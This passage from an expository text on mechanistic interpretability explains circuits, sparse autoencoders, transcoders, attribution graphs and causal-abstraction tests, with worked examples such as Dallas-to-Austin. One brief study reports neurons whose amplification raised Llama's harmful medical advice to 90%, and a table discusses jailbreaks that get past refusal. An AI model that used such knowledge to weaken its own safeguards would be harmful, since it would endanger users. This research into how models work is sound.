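Interventions of this kind produced some of the first detailed circuits in language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes among the early examples a circuit for identifying indirect objects, which Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2, a small model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this prediction to 26 attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others reduce attention to the repeated name, and the last ones copy the name that remains.

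### A network that adds by rotation

A patch shows where an effect passes but not what the network computes there. The fullest known account of such a computation comes from a very small network. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with only one layer. It had learned to add whole numbers modulo 113, which means taking the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

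Clocks work the same way with 12 in place of 113. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, and a person can find this by turning the hand. The network's method resembles a clock with several hands that move at different speeds. It first turns each number $n$ into a position on a circle, $\cos(wn)$ and $\sin(wn)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ sets the speed of the hand. It then combines the positions of the two inputs by multiplying and adding:

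$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

These are the standard trigonometric identities for the sum of two angles. Finally, the network compares the result with every possible answer $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

If $c$ is the right answer, then $a+b-c$ is 0 or 113, so the hand has made a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1. For any other answer, the cosine is lower.

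On the clock, each hour is 30 degrees. Nine o'clock has a cosine of 0 and a sine of −1, and five o'clock has a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of 0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for their sum. Comparing the sum with two o'clock gives 1, comparing it with three o'clock gives 0.87, and comparing it with eight o'clock, directly opposite two o'clock, gives −1.

With only one slow hand for 113 numbers, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The network uses five speeds, $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the cosines. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and an answer one too high or too low would score about −2.

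Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of these cosines accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing the five speeds from the output made the network perform worse, while removing the others did not.

This is the kind of explanation the new mechanists ask for, because it identifies the activity at each step between input and output. The input-output rule, "add and take the remainder", would also describe a pocket calculator, which works quite differently. A contribution score would be even less informative. If the network is always correct and the second number is equally likely to be any value, knowing only the first leaves all 113 answers equally likely. The effect comes entirely from the interaction between the two numbers, so Shapley values give each number exactly half the credit in all 12,769 possible sums.

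This task was unusually easy to interpret, though, because mathematicians have known the trigonometric identities for centuries, and a researcher who sees sines and cosines in the network's weights can recognise them. Researchers have no comparable formula to look for when a network answers questions about state capitals.

### From neurons to internal features

For larger networks, researchers first need units that they can name. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations $x$ of one layer as a few active internal features chosen from a large set:

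$$z = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The list $z$ is much longer than $x$, but nearly all of its entries are zero for any one input. Each entry is an internal feature. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when it is active, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ determines what it adds to $\hat{x}$. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible while keeping few entries active. A person can then look at the texts or pictures in which a feature is most active and give the feature a name, such as "Texas".

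A sparse autoencoder describes one point in the network, but not how the network gets from one point to the next. In a transformer, attention moves information between positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) explains that the effect of a typical sparse autoencoder feature is hard to trace through the next MLP because the feature combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response.

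A transcoder solves this by learning to predict the MLP's output from its input, using the same two equations as a sparse autoencoder. This makes the path from one internal feature to another explicit. Mazur and colleagues trained three transcoders and three sparse autoencoders at each of six places in an image generator and found that the transcoders were at least as accurate for the same number of active internal features.

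### Attribution graphs step by step

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to build attribution graphs, diagrams that show how a model gets from one prompt to its output. They used a cross-layer version, in which an internal feature can contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, give the calculation for the simpler version with one transcoder per layer:

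1. Run the model on the prompt and store its activations.
2. Replace every MLP with its transcoder. A transcoder is never exact, so add an error node that contains the difference between its output and the MLP's.
3. Freeze the attention, so that each position keeps drawing on the others in the same proportions as in the original run. Freeze the factors that rescale activations between layers too.
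4. Calculate the weight of every link from a source $s$ to a later target $t$.
5. Remove the weak nodes and links, then group the internal features that play the same part.

After step 3, everything between two internal features is linear, so the link weight is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} \qquad\qquad w_{s\to t} = d_s^{\top} J\, e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is how active the source is on this prompt. The effective weight $w_{s \to t}$ combines what the source adds ($d_s$, its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), the frozen route through the layers in between ($J$), and what the target responds to ($e_t$, its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$).

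Suppose an internal feature for Dallas has an activity of 5 and an effective weight of 0.4 on the internal feature for Texas. The link between them is 2. If "state" adds $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$ and the error node adds 0.4, the input to "Texas" is 3, and Dallas supplies two-thirds of it. (The figures are invented, and the example leaves out constant terms.)

A graph must be pruned to be readable. Yang and colleagues add nodes until they cover 80% of the influence on the output, and links until they cover 98%. Even after pruning, a graph may contain more than a thousand internal features.

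Each link weight in an attribution graph is itself a contribution score, an activity times a coefficient, like the $\beta_i x_i$ of a linear model. The graph adds the intermediate steps. It describes a single prompt and holds for changes small enough to leave attention the same. Mazur and colleagues note that because attention is frozen, a graph shows where attention carries information but not why the model attends there. To find out whether a link matters, a researcher has to change something and run the model again.

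### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known attribution graph, for the prompt about Dallas, comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates another group of features that makes the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas features and this second group together make the output "Austin" more likely. The graph also has a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the route through Texas is not the only one.

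To test the route, the researchers suppressed the Texas group and activated a California group taken from another prompt. The model then output "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas".

An attribution method would give each word of the prompt a score, perhaps 60% for "Dallas", 25% for "capital" and 15% for "state". At least three different models could produce these scores. One has memorised the whole question with its answer. Another links Dallas directly with Austin because the two cities often appear in the same texts. The third goes from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Only the third would answer "Sacramento" after the swap, so the experiment can distinguish it from the other two when the scores can't. The scores are still useful for choosing which words to trace, such as "Dallas" rather than "the".

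One successful swap could be due to luck or an easy prompt. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, repeated the experiment on a large scale with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They also automated the grouping with software that measures each internal feature's activity on four or five extra prompts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin", and uses fixed rules to assign the feature to a group based on where it is most active. For example, an internal feature that always responds to "Texas" goes into the Texas group, and one that responds to "is" just before "Austin" goes into a group named "Say (Austin)".

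The graph for the Dallas prompt contained 1,182 internal features. The rules sorted 458 of them into eight groups, while a person had earlier sorted 21 into five. Birardi and Paulo then took prompts about each of the other 49 states and tried to change the answer to Austin by suppressing the original state's groups and amplifying those from the Dallas graph.

| What they amplified from the Dallas graph | Answers redirected to Austin |
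|---|---|
| Groups made by the software | 40 of 49 |
| Groups made by a person | 38 of 49 |
| The most influential internal features, without groups | 6 of 49 |
| Random internal features | 0 of 49 |

The most influential internal features failed even though they carried more influence than the software's groups. A high score in the graph was therefore not enough to identify the features that redirect an answer. Across all 2,450 pairs of states, the software's groups succeeded 72.8% of the time. They did about as well on fictional characters and their authors (77.8%), but worse on products and company founders (41.7%) and on paintings and painters' first names (18.9%).

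These percentages come from a lenient test. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of the city, state and capital groups, searched for a strength that worked when the first one failed, and counted the pair as a success if any attempt succeeded. The random sets were tested the same way and almost never succeeded, so the groups clearly matter. But some of the seven combinations amplify "Say (Austin)" directly, and a success with one of those is little evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step. The winning combination included all three groups in only 15% of cases.

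### Automatic descriptions of groups

Reading a graph by hand takes an experienced researcher about two hours per prompt, according to a report that Birardi and Paulo cite. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process, including the descriptions. The method can use any unit inside the network. Its experiments used single MLP neurons because earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that circuits of neurons were about as compact as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features.

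ADAG describes each neuron by two profiles. The input profile shows how much of the neuron's activation came from each word of the prompt, and the output profile shows how much the neuron raised or lowered the logit of each likely next token. To compare two neurons, ADAG measures the similarity of their input profiles, $p$, and of their output profiles, $q$, sets negative values to zero and calculates

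$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

If either similarity is zero, so is the result. Two neurons that both respond to "Dallas" therefore stay in separate groups if one raises "Austin" and the other lowers it. This matters for experiments because switching off a group of neurons with opposite effects could leave the output unchanged. In Arora and colleagues' tests with questions about state capitals, at most 0.1% of the pairs within ADAG's groups had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10% to 23% for three standard grouping methods.

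A language model then writes several descriptions of each group. Another model predicts the group's profile using only a description and the prompts. ADAG scores each description by the correlation between the predicted and actual profiles, and keeps the one with the highest score.

Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with a human expert's for eight groups that people had already picked out in the Dallas circuit of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. For describing inputs, the language model scored 0.77 on average and the expert 0.78. For describing outputs, the language model scored 0.81 and the expert 0.65. However, the language model's result was the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same score they report, and the judge was also a language model. The comparison shows that automatic descriptions are usable, but not that they are better than a careful person's.

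The more convincing test ran ADAG from start to finish and switched off the groups it found. Llama normally gave "Austin" a 96.5% probability as the answer to the Dallas question.

| Group switched off | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| "capital city first token" | The top answer became "Texas" (93.4%) |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" fell to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | "Austin" rose to 98.4% |
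| Most of the others | Hardly any |

The first result fits the two-step account very well, because without the group that promotes capitals, the model completed only the first step and answered with the state. The second shows that the answer depends only partly on the Dallas group. For the question whose answer is Sacramento, switching off the "Los Angeles California" group left "Sacramento" at 89.1%, so either the model has other routes to that answer or the group is missing some of the relevant neurons.

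The labels are less stable than the experiments. Arora and colleagues call the labels accurate, but in their appendix group 13 is "Oklahoma Tulsa" in one list and "Ohio Oklahoma" in another, and group 8 is "not[factual city answers]" in the first and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in the second. A reader who relied on the label alone could form quite different ideas of what a group does, depending on the list.

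ADAG can also explain why a single word contributes. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt in which an impatient user complains of "ridiculous" advice and asks about leftover pills. Llama gave harmful medical advice in 28% of its answers. One group of 23 neurons responded to "ridiculous". Switching the group off reduced the share of harmful answers to 12%, and doubling its activity raised it to 90%. Switching off another group, which responded to "pills", raised the share to 88%, so that group worked as a safeguard.

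A contribution score might have shown that "ridiculous" made harmful answers more likely. The experiment also identified the neurons that carry this effect and those that oppose it. But ADAG's label for the first group, "ridiculous-to-introductory", doesn't explain why a complaint about bad advice would make the model less careful. The reason is probably in the training data, as it was for the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier.

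### Models that take in pictures

Yang and colleagues extended attribution graphs to Gemma-3-4B, a model that accepts pictures as well as text. A separate network turns each picture into 256 image tokens, which the model processes alongside the words. The researchers trained one transcoder per layer, 34 in all, on pictures and text together.

Internal features are harder to name for images than for text. A word that activates a feature is easy to read, but an image token has no obvious meaning, so the researchers used maps of where the vision network attends. They found that these maps sometimes failed to mark any relevant region. They also grouped the internal features by hand.

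One error in their study shows what a graph can add. Given an image of a six-fingered hand, the model answered that the hand had five fingers. The graph contained a direct route from a visual internal feature for hands to internal features for the number five, but no internal feature for six objects. In an addition problem, by contrast, the researchers found internal features that respond to groups of three. So the model apparently didn't count the fingers but answered with the usual number for a hand. A heat map would probably have highlighted the hand whether or not the model had counted.

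Yang and colleagues suspect that the picture-processing network never passed on the number of fingers, but they report no intervention to check this. They did test another graph by intervention. They gave the model a picture of Mars with the words "This is the planet", suppressed its internal visual features for Mars and activated those they had found with a picture of Earth. The later internal features and the answer changed to Earth. They ran these experiments on a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, judged the results by eye and studied only one model, so their findings are best read as worked examples.

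### Models that produce pictures

Mazur and colleagues applied the method to FLUX.1, which generates pictures from a written prompt. It starts with random noise and removes it in steps, four in the version they studied. Early in the network, separate MLPs process the words and the picture, which influence each other only through attention. Each graph explains one internal feature, such as one that responds to red regions, at one step, rather than the whole picture.

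The researchers built graphs for 20 prompts at all four steps to see how the words' influence changes. At the first step, 89.9% of the influence in the graphs came from the text side of the network. By the last step, 5.4% did, and the rest came from the picture so far. Interventions gave consistent results: when the researchers suppressed the text-side group for "cat" during the first two steps, the cat disappeared from 72.2% of the pictures, but when they suppressed it during the last two, the cat never disappeared. The reason "cat" contributes therefore changes between steps, and a single score for the word would average over those changes.

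Graphs can also show that one feature suppresses others. On prompts about dogs, one text-side internal feature was active and had negative links to the internal features for cats. Inverting that feature alone never turned a dog into a cat in 36 pictures, and suppressing the dog features alone did so once. Doing both produced a cat in 36.1% of the pictures. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that the strengths of the changes also differed between these conditions, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the second change.

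When asked for a white stop sign, FLUX.1 usually draws a red one. The graph for "red" shows that the word "white" lowers the activity of the internal feature for red, while internal features that associate stop signs with red raise it and usually have the stronger effect. This explains why "stop sign" contributes to redness even though the prompt asks for another colour.

It also suggests a remedy, suppressing the associations along with "red" itself. Suppressing four internal features could work merely because it is more than one, so the researchers compared five sets on eight prompts with 30 pictures each. Four of the sets contained "red" and three other features, chosen in different ways. An annotator judged the pictures without knowing which set had produced each one.

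| What the researchers suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| "Red" only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| "Red" and the three most active on the prompt's words | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| "Red" and the three that differ most from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| "Red" and the three most often active together with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| "Red" and three taken from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

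The graph's companions gave the requested colour most often, but their lead of 5.4 percentage points over the next best set was not statistically significant. They had a clearer advantage in destroying the object less often. When the requested object was a blue strawberry, the strawberry disappeared from all 30 pictures, perhaps because the network relies on redness to produce one. On two other image generators, the graph's companions did better than the next best set on both measures, as judged only by a vision-language model.

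Simply selecting features by co-activity changed the colour nearly as well as using a graph, but it would not have shown that "white" and "stop sign" had opposite effects.

The researchers also measured how much of each target their graphs leave unexplained. When the target is an internal feature, other named internal features account for 84% of its input on the text side but only 46% on the picture side. On the picture side, another 30% comes from error nodes, which contain whatever the transcoders got wrong or the search didn't reach, and most of the remainder comes from the raw input or is lost in pruning.

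## Testing whether a traced mechanism is the real one

An attribution graph may only split one contribution score into many smaller ones, since each link weight is itself a contribution score. A sceptic can still ask why each link contributes as much as it does, just as the user asked about the robot. For example, the graph may show that Dallas supplies two-thirds of the input to "Texas" without explaining why. A more detailed graph would only add more links to explain.

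One reply is that a link provides more information than a share. Two robots with different rules had the same Shapley value of 3/8 because averaging had removed the information about their rules. A link involves no averaging, and its coefficient can be used to make predictions as long as attention stays frozen. In the Dallas example, where the coefficient is 0.4, reducing the Dallas feature's activity from 5 to 3 would lower the input to "Texas" by 0.8.

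A chain of links also lets researchers predict the effect of changing an intermediate step. *Circuit Tracing* presents a graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route handles only the last digits. Internal features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair, which favours sums ending in 5. Other routes estimate the size of the sum, and all the routes together produce 95. If the graph is right, disrupting the last-digit route should not change the estimate of the sum's size.

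The researchers set the "ends in 6" features to the negative of their normal activity, and the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as though the model had added 9 to itself. Nobody could have predicted from scores of 40% for "36" and 60% for "59" which digit would change. The pattern didn't hold well when the researchers did the same to the "ends in 9" features. The model should have answered 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it answered 91.

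Every explanation leaves something unexplained, so a sceptic can always ask why each step works. The rule that fast balls break glass explains the broken window without explaining why glass is brittle. Under Woodward's condition, a step still explains if it correctly predicts what would happen if something were changed, which an experiment can check.

### Where the reply fails

The steps in an explanation need accurate names. In a graph for the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the researchers' "Michael Jordan" group includes an internal feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". The grouping is reasonable for this prompt, where the feature helps produce "basketball", but a prediction about other texts based on the group's name could easily be wrong.

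Freezing attention hides some causes. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model in the same study completes the acronym with "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence on this output in the graph. The researchers suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph leaves out. Their experiments on the graph also kept attention fixed, so they could not reveal the missing influence.

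Error nodes end the chain, because they have no incoming links. To measure how much they matter, the researchers take the absolute values of all link weights and scale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting table of weights, the influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the words of the prompt rather than at error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted toward influential nodes. Suppose "Austin" gets 80% of its input from "Texas", "Texas" gets 80% of its input from "Dallas", and error nodes supply the rest. Completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a longer chain would lower it further.

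One example graph in *Circuit Tracing*, for a prompt about an acronym, had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open software library for building such graphs, reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 on two small models. Pruning also lowers the scores. A graph for a different acronym had a completeness score of 0.87 with 236 nodes, but 0.70 with the 55 nodes left by the default pruning setting.

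### The replacement model and the original

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, in which transcoders replace the MLPs, and the original model may work differently. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The graph for a single prompt includes error nodes that make the replacement's output match the original's exactly, so this match is not evidence that the mechanisms match.

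*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that matching outputs tests only behaviour, so two different mechanisms with the same outputs would pass equally well. It compares the replacement model to a model organism, a species that biologists study to learn about another. But it notes that when researchers swap Texas for California, they read the effect from the original model. An intervention can therefore test a mechanism in a way that matching outputs cannot.

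*Circuit Tracing* reports two broader tests with interventions. In the first, the influence of one internal feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature in the original model. In the second, the researchers made the same change in the original model and in the replacement model used to build the graph. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences then grew from layer to layer, and the sizes of the effects became badly wrong. The graphs are therefore more reliable for the next step than for a long chain, which is a problem for the reply to the sceptic because it relies on chains.

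A graph that is easier to read can be less accurate. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, while a cross-layer transcoder placed them all in the first layer. In the longer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other as the computation proceeds. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph leaves out part of the mechanism.

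### Keeping or removing a circuit

To test whether a circuit is sufficient, a researcher keeps it running and sets everything else to its average activity. To test whether it is necessary, the researcher does the reverse. If $m$ measures the behaviour, $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything at its average, the usual scores are

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad\qquad \text{share lost} = \frac{m(M) - m(M \setminus C)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

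The share of a behaviour that a circuit reproduces on its own is often called its faithfulness. In an invented example, the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento" is 4 in the whole model, 0 with every component set to its average, 3 with only the circuit running, and 3 with only the circuit removed. The circuit alone reproduces 75% of the behaviour, but removing it reduces the behaviour by only 25%, because another route through the model can produce most of it.

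Circuits that people can interpret may have low faithfulness. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a study of circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features, in which the circuits the researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21. Removing some of the error nodes severely disrupted the model, so the interpretable part depended on error nodes that nobody had interpreted.

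A removal test can miss a part that the model normally uses. In 2023, Tom McGrath and colleagues found that when they switched off one component of a language model, later components could compensate for it. For this reason, *Circuit Tracing* considers strict necessity too narrow a standard for mechanisms that work in parallel.

A simpler measure, the circuit error, is the share of inputs for which the circuit alone gives a different output from the model $f$:

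$$\text{error} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[C(x_k) = f(x_k)\bigr]$$

An error of zero on the prompts used to find a circuit is weak evidence that the circuit is the real mechanism, so the researcher should also measure the error on new prompts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites circuits that failed when the type of input changed, and edits to a model's stored facts that stopped working when the question was rephrased.

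### Which claims the evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues use three levels of causal question, about association, intervention and counterfactuals, to separate claims that researchers often confuse. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests, except when a "jailbreak" prompt gets it to answer.

| What the researcher finds | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
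| A layer's activations predict whether the model refuses | Information about refusal is present in the layer | The layer computes the refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the only mechanism, or the change works on new jailbreaks |
| For one jailbreak prompt, a certain change would have produced a refusal | The change matters for that prompt | The same change works on other prompts |

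On this view, a successful patch shows that a component is sufficient to change the output on average. Calling the component "the mechanism" implies that it is also necessary and that no other component would have the same effect. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual claim about a particular prompt, and argue that such claims mostly can't be verified without additional supervision.

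That seems too pessimistic for changes to activations. Somebody had to infer the unseen conditions to find out what a robot would have done with the person five metres away. But a neural network's file contains everything that determines its output, so a researcher can run the same prompt again with the component switched off. It is harder to decide what "without the component" means. The researcher could set the component to zero, to its average or to its value on another prompt, and could let later components respond or hold them fixed. These choices can give different answers, and Joshi and colleagues rightly ask researchers to state them.

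A pilot study compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The result depends on how the annotators ranked verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so it doesn't mean half of the findings are wrong.

### Many explanations of one network

A circuit that passes every available test may not be the only one that does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained on the rule for the stairway light, which is on when exactly one switch is up. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 of them each followed the rule perfectly on their own.

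Méloux and colleagues then looked for ways to label each neuron as a logic gate. For example, a neuron that adds up the two switches has an activity of 0, 1 or 2. A threshold between 0 and 1 makes it a detector for "at least one switch is up", while a threshold between 1 and 2 makes it a detector for "both switches are up". The perfect circuits had 45,543 consistent sets of labels in total, an average of 535.8 each. They also worked in the other direction, choosing two algorithms for the rule and searching for neurons that matched the algorithms' steps. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

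The problem became worse in wider networks, where the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Networks that learned several rules at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

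Some of this ambiguity comes from forcing each neuron into a yes-or-no label. The neuron with activities 0, 1 and 2 counts raised switches, and both labels only partly describe that count. But forced labels don't explain the 85 different circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may not have the same problem, but argue that someone would need to show why it would disappear.

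Having several explanations for the same network may not matter if all of them help people predict and control it. This is less satisfactory for an engineer who has to decide which part to repair. More demanding tests may rule out some explanations. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network and to give a causal reason for leaving any part out.

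### Patches that use a dormant pathway

Activation patching can produce the expected output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x) \qquad\qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

Only the third unit carries the input's effect to the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it were active, but its activity is always 0.

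If we run the network with $x = 1$ and patch in information from a run with $x = 5$, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as in the $x = 5$ run, even though the third unit, which normally carries the signal, still has a value of 1. The patch took the difference between the runs in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, and passed half of it to the normally dormant second unit. The matching output could make it seem that the patch had found where the network keeps its input.

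The change is also smaller than the normal difference between the two runs, (4, 0, 4), so a check for unusually large changes would have missed the problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes the same point about patches in general.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, in the circuit for indirect objects. They used sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and looked for information about which name came first. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name:

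$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{preference after the patch}}{\text{preference before}}$$

A computer search found one direction in the eighth layer's MLP that reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Yet patching the whole MLP increased that preference by 8%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. At least 2,304 of the MLP's 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the output, so a search has many directions to combine with a dormant one.

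These comparisons are useful checks, but neither is conclusive alone. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the stream of activations that carries information between layers. This direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, and they confirmed its role with other experiments. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that the direction had a larger effect than patching everything at that location, which reduced the preference by 123.6%.

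In the toy network, the distinction between a normal and a dormant pathway depends on how one describes the hidden units. After a suitable rotation, the misleading direction becomes the one that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix separate components of the network. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues defended the search method in 2024 by arguing that directions like this are still useful for predicting and controlling the model. Both sides could be right, because the patch does change the output as predicted, but that isn't enough to show that the MLP normally supplies the information about which name came first.

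### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a stricter standard for the claim that a network uses a particular algorithm. The algorithm is a small causal model with named variables, and a map links each variable to part of the network's activations. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the activations linked to it. For the Dallas prompt, the test goes like this:

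1. Propose an algorithm: find the city's state, then find the state's capital.
2. Run the network on the Dallas prompt and on the same prompt with Oakland.
3. In the algorithm, keep Dallas as the city but set the state to its value for Oakland, California. The output is Sacramento.
4. In the network, copy the activations linked to "state" from the Oakland run into the Dallas run.
5. Check whether the network also outputs Sacramento.

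The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the two agree:

$$IIA = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Bigl[f\bigl(x_k;\, h_V \leftarrow h_V(x'_k)\bigr) = g\bigl(x_k;\, V \leftarrow V(x'_k)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the network, $g$ is the algorithm, $V$ is the variable, $h_V$ is the part of the activations linked to $V$, and $x_k$ and $x'_k$ are the two inputs.

A network usually spreads a variable over many neurons, so researchers train a reversible transformation that collects it in one place. Most studies allow only linear transformations, such as rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction also permits nonlinear ones. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that when nonlinear transformations are allowed, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the same task,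 at least for interventions that copy values from other runs.

The theorem assumes that the possible inputs are countable, no layer loses information about the input, every layer can produce every output, the algorithm's steps fit into the order of the layers, and the network solves the task. Roughly, since every input produces a different pattern of activations, a complicated enough transformation can identify the input, carry out the algorithm itself and set the activations to give the right output.

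Sutter and colleagues also trained such transformations. With the most complex ones, a single algorithm for the indirect-object task matched untrained language models with 100% accuracy, even though these models could not do the task. On a task that compares pairs of inputs, the match with small untrained networks was over 80% accurate.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right transformation or that it will work on new inputs. For one algorithm in the comparison task, accuracy stayed near 50% even with complex transformations, perhaps because they were still too small. Linear transformations were also more informative, because in the largest language model that Sutter and colleagues tested, they came close to a perfect match only after the model had learned the task. A researcher can therefore run the same search on an untrained network as a control, and should distrust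 a method that does as well on that network as on the trained one.

Restricting the search to linear transformations assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they store some of it in other ways. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a linear search may miss a real mechanism, while an unrestricted search can find one that doesn't exist.

### How much detail an explanation needs

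Philosophers disagree about whether explanations of AI systems should go into this much detail. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argued in 2024 that explaining a system piece by piece doesn't show how it works as a whole, and that safety requires understanding the whole. They want researchers to look for mechanisms as life scientists do, by coordinating several methods. Marcin Rabiza similarly proposes dividing a network into parts, finding out what each part does and combining the findings into one account, which may reveal things that simpler methods miss.

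Stefan Buijsman, who applied Woodward's account to AI in 2022, judges the depth of an explanation by its accuracy, breadth and abstraction. A circuit does badly on breadth and abstraction because it describes one network and sometimes only one prompt.

The network for the stairway light supports Buijsman in one respect. "The light is on when exactly one switch is up" is true under all 45,702 explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, so it has much better evidence than any particular circuit. But someone who knew only the rules of addition could not have predicted that Claude would answer 98 after the change to "ends in 6". Buijsman's account also counts accuracy, so a rule loses depth if the mechanism behind it makes the model depart from the rule in unusual cases.

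A mechanism can use abstract variables. In the graph for the acronym "DAG", three internal features respond to the word "Digital" with different capitalisation and in different contexts. The researchers treated them as one group because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. Suppressing each feature separately would test this grouping, which is too coarse if the effects on the answer differ. If the effects are the same, separating the features adds nothing to the explanation of "DAG".

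## Reasons for decisions in robots with explicit plans and goals

In many robots, programmers wrote the intermediate steps that lead to a decision, so researchers don't have to decode them from a network's activations, as they do with a language model. A home robot may have separate programs for planning tasks, driving and looking for people, and each can keep a log. An explanation can then mention a plan, a failed check or a penalty for collisions.

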